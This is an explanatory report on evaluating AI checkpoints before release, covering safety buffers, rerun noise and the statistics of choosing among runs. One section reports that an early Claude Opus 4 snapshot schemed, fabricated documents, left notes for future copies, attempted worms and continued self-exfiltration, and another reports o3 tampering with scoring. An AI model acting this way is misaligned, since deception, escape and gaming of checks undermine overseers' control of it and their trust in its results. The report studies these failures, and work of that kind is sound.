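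A 2026 case suggests that a developer can be badly wrong to assume that a model will improve only slightly after an early checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines the results of hacking tests into a single index. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is two or three months ahead. The chart includes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger version from April, which Anthropic gave to participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for cyber defence. Epoch AI suggests that the existence of two versions helps explain why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Differences in testing conditions may account for part of the gap between the two versions, though the UK AI Security Institute also tested two checkpoints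 of the model.

Past pairs of checkpoints are the obvious basis for a bound. If a developer's last five models each gained between 2 and 6 points on a test after the near-final checkpoint, a bound of 10 points would be reasonable for the next model if the training method stayed the same. Developers have these figures because they test throughout training. But a single bound for all subjects would be unsafe, because a small average gain could include a large one in biology or hacking, as the uneven checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 suggest.

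Nobody outside OpenAI could calculate whether the buffer was large enough for o1. OpenAI used "indicators" that map test results to possible risk levels. When a result met or seemed to approach an indicator's threshold, OpenAI's safety group looked more closely and then decided on the level. OpenAI's discussion of hacking gives no score that would have meant "medium" risk, so readers had only o1-preview's scores, which OpenAI had already judged low-risk, as an informal marker.

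When an earlier checkpoint is close to a capability limit, a developer cannot realistically bound the gains from later training tightly enough to show that the released model stays below the limit. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached Anthropic's rule-out limits for autonomous research, so an earlier checkpoint at that level would have left no room for further gains. A developer in that position can test the final model, or it can apply the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that they are necessary, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

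Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 policies differed on when to retest a model. Anthropic relied on a buffer between successive assessments and did not require a test of the final model. OpenAI wrote that it would evaluate all its frontier models, including at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of how much training a model has received that also counts efficiency improvements. It is unclear whether OpenAI was promising to test every final version.

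A rule based on computing power catches large pretraining runs but can miss the kind of change that OpenAI made to o1. Post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions may use very little computing power and still raise its scores. Whatever the law requires, a developer could rerun a quick set of automated tests after each change to the weights, and repeat the full assessment if any score moved by more than, say, half the bound. That would have been practical for o1's hacking challenges, which needed no human testers. OpenAI published no such comparison of scores for the release of 5 December, and its system card doesn't cover the improved version of 17 December.

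The buffer argument is valid, but OpenAI's published account of o1 doesn't contain enough information to apply it. The conclusion that o1 fell below the company's limits may well have been correct, but readers had to rely on the company's judgement, despite some evidence that the tested version was unusually weak.

### An early Claude Opus 4 that looked more dangerous

With o1, the worry was that the released model was more dangerous than the one tested. In the spring of 2025, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had the opposite experience with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had hired it to examine an early snapshot of the model for its willingness and ability to commit sabotage.

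Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. The snapshot was also worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally", because it schemed so often in situations where deception was useful.

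Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour itself and attributed most of it to a fault in the snapshot. The model was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation begins. Most of Apollo's tests used prompts with an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic also said that artificial details, such as toy company names, made the absolute level of risk uncertain. Despite these caveats, it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

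While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but did not believe the omission was the only cause, and it had to make several other changes to the training to fix the problem. In a related test, Anthropic told the model to play roles such as a medical advice app that sells sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model's compliance rate fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. According to Anthropic, the final model very rarely obeyed seriously harmful prompts. When it did, the user had generally also written a long opening to the model's answer for it to continue.

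At least one fault was still largely present in the released model. Late in training, Anthropic noticed that the model would usually continue copying itself out of the company's servers if it believed it had already begun. Ordinary training hadn't corrected this, and the targeted fixes came very late. Anthropic considered its security good enough to prevent such an escape and found that the model generally avoided starting one.

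When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it acknowledged in the model's card that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Based partly on its own automated audits of similar scenarios, it believed that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market in such situations. Apollo Research later compared the early snapshot directly with the released model, with Anthropic's permission, and found that the released version schemed at significantly lower rates. It published the comparison on 19 June in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025).

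Anthropic correctly predicted the direction of the change, but released the model before anyone had checked the prediction with Apollo's tests. The sequence is also good evidence for testing early, because Apollo warned about a version with a serious fault while Anthropic could still repair it. An evaluator who saw only the repaired model could not have given that warning.

The safety-buffer argument doesn't work for behaviour of this kind. In a capability test, the main fear is that more training will add skill, so a margin in one direction is enough. But a tendency to deceive can rise or fall sharply with the mix of training data, and here one missing dataset contributed to a large change. If Anthropic had made the same mistake after Apollo's test, Apollo would have reported a reassuring result for a model that then became much worse. Evaluators therefore need to repeat behavioural tests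 on the final version, whether the early result was good or bad. It would be a mistake to read Apollo's advice as a verdict on the released Opus 4, or o1's hacking scores as a measure of the released o1's abilities.

### How much time outsiders gain

Outside evaluators don't always get the extra time meant to compensate for testing an older version. METR received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 only a week before the model's release in February 2025, so its test was both short and run on an outdated model. OpenAI's own staff may have had longer, but extra time for internal testing doesn't make the result more independent.

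METR had better access to o3. Besides 15 days with the early checkpoints, it had a subset of OpenAI's internal results to help it interpret its own. The American and British government institutes also had early access to o3 and o4-mini, and the British institute received an early version of the safeguards. An assessor with both an early checkpoint and a launch candidate can do the slow work on the checkpoint, then use the launch candidate to check whether anything has changed.

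Even when an earlier version is tested well, later training can change the score for unexpected reasons. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. METR counted successful cheating as failure. If OpenAI had then trained the model to cheat less, its score could have risen because honest attempts replaced disqualified ones, without the model learning anything new about programming.

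By 2026 at least one outside group could compare versions directly. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page has a summary of its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which lists a comparison with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints on deception, scheming and sabotage. Such access lets an evaluator measure how much a model changed late in training instead of relying on the developer's claim that it changed little. Apollo has also called for third parties to assess whole training runs, which would give them checkpoints that a developer might not otherwise offer.

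## How much does a score change when the same test is run again?

A gap between two checkpoints' scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much one checkpoint's score changes when the same test is run again. The score typically changes by a point or two on a coding test with 500 tasks, but can easily change by 10 points on a test with 20 tasks.

### Why identical runs diverge

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model draws one. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

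In practice, runs at temperature 0 can still differ because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A model's probabilities come from billions of such operations, and their order can change with the hardware, how the processors share the work and how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one ranks first.

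The test environment can also change between runs. A command may time out in one run and finish in the next, or an earlier attempt may leave files behind. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of office work in 23 business applications, limits such changes by locking the software versions and restoring every application to the same starting state before each task. Testers have less control over a model hosted on a provider's servers, because the provider can change the software and routing behind it at any time without changing the model's name (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026, *Identical Runs, Different Results*).

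One different token may change only the wording of a short answer, but in an agentic test the effect can grow, because the model reads its own earlier words and the results of its earlier actions before choosing the next one. Bjarnason and colleagues traced this in two runs of one model at temperature 0, on a task to add a feature to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were the same, but then one run planned to "search" for the relevant code and the other planned to "check" it. The first run looked in one file, while the second looked through a whole directory and saw more of the surrounding code. The first put its change in the wrong place and broke the program, and the second solved the task.

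Such early splits were normal. For one of their agents, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Both are within the first 1% of a typical attempt, so the difference has nearly the whole task to grow.

### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores change between runs of SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test with 500 tasks. They ran all 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

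A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The table gives five of the configurations.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average of ten runs | Lowest and highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% to 65.0% | 1.1 points |
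| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% to 32.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% to 21.4% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% to 26.4% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% to 25.2% | 1.8 |

Setting the temperature to 0, which a tester might do to make results more repeatable, did not reduce the standard deviation for any combination of model and scaffold. The standard deviation was higher in four of the six cases, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it, so the increases may be due to chance. The lower temperature clearly reduced DeepSWE-preview's average score with the nano-agent scaffold, which fell by 11 points.

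With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. At 1.5 points, that means 9 runs of each agent for a true difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point.

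The totals also don't show how many tasks had mixed results. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five attempts, the agent solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% only some of the time, and 47.1% not at all. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

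All three models were open, and none was among the largest systems of early 2026. Devstral-2, the biggest, has 123 billion parameters, and the other two have 32 billion each. The study covers only one benchmark. Its figures are good evidence that a coding score can move by several points without any change to the agent, but they are not an estimate of the noise in a frontier developer's results.

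### Stronger models and other kinds of work

At least one frontier model was steadier on most tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, on 50 computer-use tasks. The average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The model earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. Nearly all the variation must therefore have come from two tasks. If both failures happened in the same run and the other four runs scored the same, the standard deviation would be 1.8 points. Five runs are enough to show that the model was consistent on this test, but the exact standard deviation may depend on one unlucky run.

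A strong model can be much less consistent when success depends on a particular idea. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve published machine-learning methods, with four runs on each of six benchmarks. The runs gave similar results where the gains came from routine engineering. On the PFDelta benchmark, success depended on finding a non-obvious way to restate the training objective. The model found it in two of the four runs, so the average score describes neither outcome well.

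Whether noise changes a ranking depends on how far apart the scores are. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports three rounds of results for eight agents that try to make programs faster. The leading agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, a range of 7.5 points. It still finished first in every round because its worst score was slightly above the runner-up's best. Among lower-ranked agents, whose scores were closer together, the order changed between rounds.

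Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared coding agents whose results were very close. They asked each agent to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and measured each result by its AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Three agents each worked with two models, and each of the six pairings had 52 runs. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the six average AUCs spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same pairing. When the researchers compared agents using the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons.

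Training and scoring the same finished program again changed its AUC by only about 0.0002, so the variation came almost entirely from agents writing different programs. Even a real improvement could be missed in a small sample. A larger model raised the average AUC by 0.0091, more than seven times the uncertainty in that average, yet the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between one run of each. These results come from a single task, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would rank on others.

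### Rerunning the tasks and replacing the tasks

The noise from rerunning a fixed set of tasks follows from the success rates on the individual tasks. Suppose a test has $N$ tasks and the model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$. One attempt at that task gives a 1 or a 0, with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) If the outcomes on different tasks are independent, their variances add up. The score is the number of successes divided by $N$, so its variance is

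$$\text{Var}_{\text{rerun}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

Tasks that the model solves half the time add the most to the variance, while tasks that it always or never solves add nothing. With 20 tasks at $p = 0.5$, the sum of $p(1-p)$ is 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the variance of the score is 5/400 = 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points. About three quarters of runs would score from 40% to 60%, and the rest would differ from 50% by at least 15 points.

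| Number of tasks, all with *p* = 0.5 | Standard deviation of one run | Standard deviation of a ten-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Tests for dangerous capabilities often have few tasks, because realistic tasks are expensive to build. CyBench, the hacking test that xAI uses, has 40. For the same mix of success rates, scores on a 20-task test have five times the standard deviation of scores on a 500-task test. The figures in the table are upper limits if task results are independent, since real tests include tasks that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. But a model whose skill is close to the level being tested may solve many tasks only some of the time, and developers most need a precise score for such a model.

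*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build websites, includes two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature 0, under conditions that differed only after a first attempt had failed. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) switched between success and failure. A task with success probability $p$ switches with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the average of $p(1-p)$ was about 0.058. The formula then gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the whole test and 5.4 points for a single project of 20 tasks.

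Scores on some projects changed much more than that. With another model, the success rate on one project fell from 60% to 25%. That project may have contained unusually many uncertain tasks, or one early mistake may have caused several tasks to fail. In the second case, the outcomes are not independent, and the formula understates the noise.

Rerunning a test cannot show how much the score depends on which tasks its designers happened to choose. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between reruns prediction noise and the variation from the choice of tasks data noise. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and $\mu$ is the model's average success rate across that pool, the variance of a single run's score is

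$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N} = \frac{\text{E}[p(1-p)]}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{N}$$

Here E means the average over the pool. The first term on the right is the rerun noise, and the second is the noise from choosing the tasks. Averaging $K$ runs divides the first term by $K$ but leaves the second unchanged.

A model that always solves half the tasks in a pool and never solves the rest has the same average score across the pool as a model that solves every task half the time. On a fixed 20-task test, the first model gets the same score in every run, while the second model's score has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If the tester draws 20 new tasks for each run, both models' scores have a standard deviation of 11 points. The first model's score on the fixed test is therefore repeatable, but it estimates ability across the pool no more precisely than one run of the second model does.

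The same split applies to DeepSWE-preview's 34.4%. A single run on 500 randomly chosen tasks would have a total standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 points between reruns, which leaves about 1.5 for the choice of tasks. More reruns would not remove the variation from task choice. Their calculation that 36 runs can detect a 1-point difference therefore applies to these 500 tasks, and the result might not hold on 500 others.

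Two models are easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If two models score around 50% and a tester ignores the fact that they answered the same questions, the gap between their scores must be about 11 points to reach the usual level of statistical significance. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging several answers to each question, lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

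The gain is even larger when the models are closely related, as checkpoints are. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. The noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the rerun noise, so repeated runs could remove most of the uncertainty about which training run was better. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 times its standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate). This makes the comparison of the two training runs more reliable, but it cannot show which of the five checkpoints is best because it treats them as interchangeable.

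Results for individual tasks also make rerun noise easier to estimate. Five overall scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. In Wang's simulated test, with 100 questions and five runs, variance estimates based on individual answers varied about 500 times less than estimates based on the five totals.

### Two checkpoints, ten attempts each

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

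The success rate doubled from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but ten attempts are too few to estimate either rate precisely. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are plausible given the result. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate at the lower end would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, and one at the upper end would have the same chance of three or fewer. For 6 in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

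| Checkpoint | Completed attempts | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (reported April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer (reported May 2026) | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The two intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap is only a rough guide to whether two rates differ. Fisher's exact test is a more direct check. If the choice of checkpoint made no difference, the 9 successes in 20 attempts would still split 6 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). A gap of this size is therefore unremarkable even between two batches of attempts by the same checkpoint.

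Newcombe's method, a standard way of calculating an interval for the difference between two rates, puts the newer checkpoint's advantage between −12 and +60 percentage points. The results are therefore consistent with a slight decline, no change or a very large improvement. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first checkpoint, but their true rates could also be far apart.

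Some conclusions need far fewer attempts. Three complete runs are enough to show that the first checkpoint could finish the simulation under AISI's conditions, which no earlier model had done. What remains uncertain is how often it would succeed. (Ten failures would have left a different problem, since a model can fail ten times and still be capable of succeeding.)

A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", strengthens the case that the newer checkpoint was better. The first checkpoint could not complete it, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's posts don't give the first checkpoint's number of attempts, but Epoch AI reports that all other models scored 0 of 10. If that includes the first checkpoint, Fisher's test on this simulation alone gives p ≈ 0.21. An exact test that combines the evidence from both simulations without pooling their attempts gives p ≈ 0.07, which is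 suggestive but does not meet the usual 5% standard.

The newer checkpoint, labelled "April" in Epoch AI's chart, also scores higher on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Epoch AI estimates that this version is seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while the early version was very close to GPT-5.5. This evidence is broader than 20 attempts on one simulation, but it isn't fully independent, because the index includes AISI's simulations. The two versions also didn't take all the same tests, so some of the gap could come from which tests each one took.

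The comparison also depends on matching test conditions. In April, AISI gave the first checkpoint ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. In May, it again reported ten attempts and a 100-million-token limit, on a simulation with the same name and number of steps. The limit matters because performance was still improving when the models reached it, so a higher limit for one checkpoint could have produced a gap by itself. No known difference in conditions explains the gap, but one can't be ruled out because AISI does not say whether it changed the scaffold or the simulation's software between the two rounds.

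AISI also recorded how many steps each attempt completed. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Step counts can reveal a difference between two checkpoints with fewer attempts than completion counts can, because they distinguish an attempt that stops at step 31 from one that stops at step 5. AISI's charts show the average and the full range for each model. If readers had the count for every attempt, they could test the difference between the checkpoints directly.

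Even a precise comparison would cover only two simulated networks, neither of which had active defenders. For its larger set of hacking tasks, AISI calculates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs, so its intervals include noise from both. More recently, these tasks have become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones in every attempt, so running them again would reveal almost nothing about how much more it can do.

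## How far can choosing among runs or checkpoints move a result?

If a developer runs a test five times on one checkpoint and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be too high by a little more than one standard deviation of the rerun noise. The excess is less than 2 points on a typical coding test with 500 tasks, but can be almost 13 points on a test with 20. Publishing only the worst score makes the result too low by the same amount.

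### The highest and lowest of several equal scores

Call the scores of two runs $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each is the checkpoint's true score $\mu$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them:

$$\max(X_1, X_2) = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} + \frac{|X_1 - X_2|}{2}$$

The better of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The expected value of the average is the true score, $\mu$, so any bias comes from the half-gap. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about 1.13σ, so the better of two runs overstates the true score by about 0.56σ on average.

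With *k* runs, the highest score is below a given value only if all *k* scores are. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, the expected highest score is

$$E[\max] = \mu + \sigma\, e(k), \qquad e(k) = k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

The bell curve is symmetrical, so the expected lowest score is $\mu - \sigma\,e(k)$.

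| Number of runs | *e(k)* | Shift if σ = 1.5 points | Shift if σ = 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 24.7 |

The 1.5-point value is the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. The 11-point value is an illustration that assumes a 20-task test on which the model has a 50% chance of solving each task. A developer with five runs of such a test could announce about 63% from the best run and report about 37% from the worst as evidence of safety, although the true score is 50%.

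Each extra run adds less to the shift than the one before. Going from 2 runs to 10 adds almost one standard deviation, while going from 10 to 50 adds only 0.7. Even the 180 scores in the earlier example would produce a shift of only about 2.7 standard deviations, or 4 points at σ = 1.5, if they were independent and all the configurations were equally good.

Measurements on older kinds of machine learning match the formula well. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures the gain from training the same classifier with several random seeds and reporting only the best AUC. For random forests, which combine many decision trees grown partly at random, the best of 5 seeds beat the average by 0.012, the best of 10 by 0.016 and the best of 100 by 0.026, averaged over 1,965 datasets. Dividing each gain by *e(k)* gives almost the same standard deviation, about 0.0104. Logistic regression gives the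 same answer whatever the seed, so choosing the best seed gained nothing.

The normal distribution is only an approximation, but the shift from choosing among repeated runs of one checkpoint has a limit whatever the shape of the noise, if the runs are independent and share the same distribution. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives this limit as $\sigma(k-1)/\sqrt{2k-1}$. For five runs it is 1.33σ, not much above the 1.16σ for normal noise.

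The shift can also be much smaller than the normal formula predicts, because no score can exceed 100%. Viakhirev and colleagues chose among eight nearly identical classifiers of handwritten digits, all more than 95% accurate, after testing each on only eight images. The normal formula predicted that the winning score would be 7.6 points above the best classifier's true accuracy, but the actual gap was 2.1 points. Similarly, if a model solves almost none of the tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities, choosing among its runs can do little to make it look safer.

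Some papers replace *e(k)* with the simpler expression $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$, which is accurate only for very large *k*. For four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03, as Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses the approximation for 50 identical variants on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and gets an expected gain of 17.7 rating points, compared with 14.3 using the exact factor. The approximation still works as an upper limit, and *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that it holds even when the candidates differ in true ability.

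### The effect on a threshold

Suppose a model's true score is above the limit for a rule-out, but noise brings a single run below it with probability *q*. All *k* independent runs stay above the limit with probability $(1-q)^k$, so the probability that at least one falls below is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With *q* = 20%, the chance that at least one of five runs falls below the limit is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A developer that kept rerunning the test until one run fell below the limit would need five runs on average.

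The same five runs lead to very different results depending on which number the developer compares with the limit. The table assumes normal noise and *q* = 20%, which puts the true score 0.84 standard deviations above the limit.

| Number of runs | Lowest run is below the limit | Average is below the limit | Highest run is below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 12% | 4% |
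| 5 | 67% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |

More runs make the average more reliable but the lowest score more misleading. For many danger tests, Anthropic uses the highest score, which corresponds to the last column, so its practice strongly protects against wrongly ruling out a dangerous capability because of bad luck.

On the 20-task test, a model with a true score of 50% scores below 40% in about 13% of runs. With five runs, the chance that at least one scores below 40% rises to 51%. A developer could then report that run and place the model below the 40% limit, although its true score is 10 points above it, without changing the model or inventing a result.

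### When the scores are related

Checkpoints from one training effort usually fail on similar tasks. If a test happens to contain many tasks that suit them, they all score too high, and choosing among them cannot increase that shared error.

Suppose every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the noise is identical. Each score can then be split into shared noise and the checkpoint's own noise:

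$$X_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

Here *F* is the same for every checkpoint, while each $\varepsilon_i$ is independent. The shared part moves all the scores equally and averages zero, so only the last part contributes to the shift:

$$\text{shift} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e(k)$$

With σ = 11 points and five checkpoints, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the shift from 12.8 points to 9.0, and one of 0.9 reduces it to 4.0. Even a high correlation leaves a noticeable shift on a small test.

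Correlation also weakens the threshold effect. With *q* = 20% and five checkpoints, the chance that at least one falls below the limit drops from 67% with independent scores to about 49% at a correlation of 0.5, and to about 31% at 0.9. These figures come from applying the earlier calculation at each fixed amount of shared luck, where the scores vary independently, and averaging the results over all possible amounts.

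Applying this discount to the standard deviation between reruns would count it twice, because that figure already excludes the luck of the task choice, which all runs of a fixed test share. DeepSWE-preview has a total standard deviation of 2.1 points. Treating the luck of the task choice as shared noise gives a correlation of about 0.5, and 2.1 × √0.5 is 1.5 points, which matches the standard deviation measured between reruns. The 1.7-point shift for the best of five runs therefore needs no further discount.

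Giving every candidate the same tasks helps limit how much selection inflates the winning score. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter language model on questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winning score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When the researchers instead gave each configuration its own eight questions, keeping the total at 64, the excess was 18.9 points. Scores on eight questions are noisier than scores on 64, and with separate questions some configurations can also get easier ones than others.

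### How many hidden variants could a claim survive?

Readers outside the company can't use these formulas to correct a published score, because they don't know how many variants there were or how correlated they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

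In their setting, a developer privately tests *k* variants of a model and submits the best one to a public leaderboard, where it leads a competitor by some margin. Yang and Chen start from the hypothesis that none of the variants is truly better than the competitor. A misleading lead is then most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, so they assume that case. They calculate the probability that the best variant would lead by at least the observed margin, averaging over shared luck as above. If the probability is 5% or less, they accept the claim that the developer is ahead, even though it submitted the best of *k* variants.

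They repeat the calculation with larger values of *k* until the claim fails, to find the largest number of variants the claim can survive at one assumed correlation. Doing this for many correlations produces a curve. A value of 17 at a correlation of 0.56 means that the claim survives up to 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve does not estimate how many variants the developer tested.

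The calculation uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because an average could hide an unusual variant. In a family of many near-copies and one very different model, the average correlation would be high, but the different model would still give the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

Yang and Chen use 27 variants as their main example because Meta privately tested that many versions of Llama 4 before a release. The table shows how large a lead a developer would need with 27 variants, and how many independent variants would require the same lead. These two columns are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the competitor's score and each variant's. The last column is for the model that ranked first on an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models.

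| Lowest correlation between variants | Lead needed with 27 variants, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent variants | Hidden variants the top model's claim survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 30 |

If the developer had tested only one version, a lead of 1.645 standard errors would be enough. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors, or about one percentage point. The last column also allows for uncertainty in the estimated standard error and correlation with the competitor. With those allowances, the claim holds for 27 hidden variants only if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.849.

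The relevant correlation between model versions depends on how the leaderboard computes its score. Yang and Chen trained five related versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions from MMLU and 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K. When they pooled all the questions, the typical correlation between two versions was 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each test equal weight, and scores on the shorter mathematics test are much noisier, so that test accounts for 91% of the variance in the combined score. The versions agreed much less on mathematics than on general knowledge, and the correlation between their combined scores was only 0.46.

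Using 0.90 where 0.46 is correct would make the estimated shift less than half as large as it should be. But 0.46 isn't always correct. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the sample, instead of the individual questions, the correlation between the combined scores rose to 0.92. A tester therefore has to decide what is being sampled, such as questions or subjects, before choosing a correlation.

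How far selection can move a result also depends on how the developer makes the variants. In Yang and Chen's experiments, most typical correlations between combined scores were between 0.42 and 0.58, but ten versions made with a form of preference training had a typical correlation of 0.81. Frontier checkpoints that differ only by a little late training may be at least as similar, which would leave less room for selection, but nobody outside the companies has the data to check this.

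Yang and Chen also examined 394 leaderboard claims that a model was better than the next one down from a different developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. With 395 models on the board, many neighbours were bound to have nearly equal scores. Ordinary noise was therefore enough to cast doubt on most of the rankings, but these results are not evidence that anyone selected a lucky variant.

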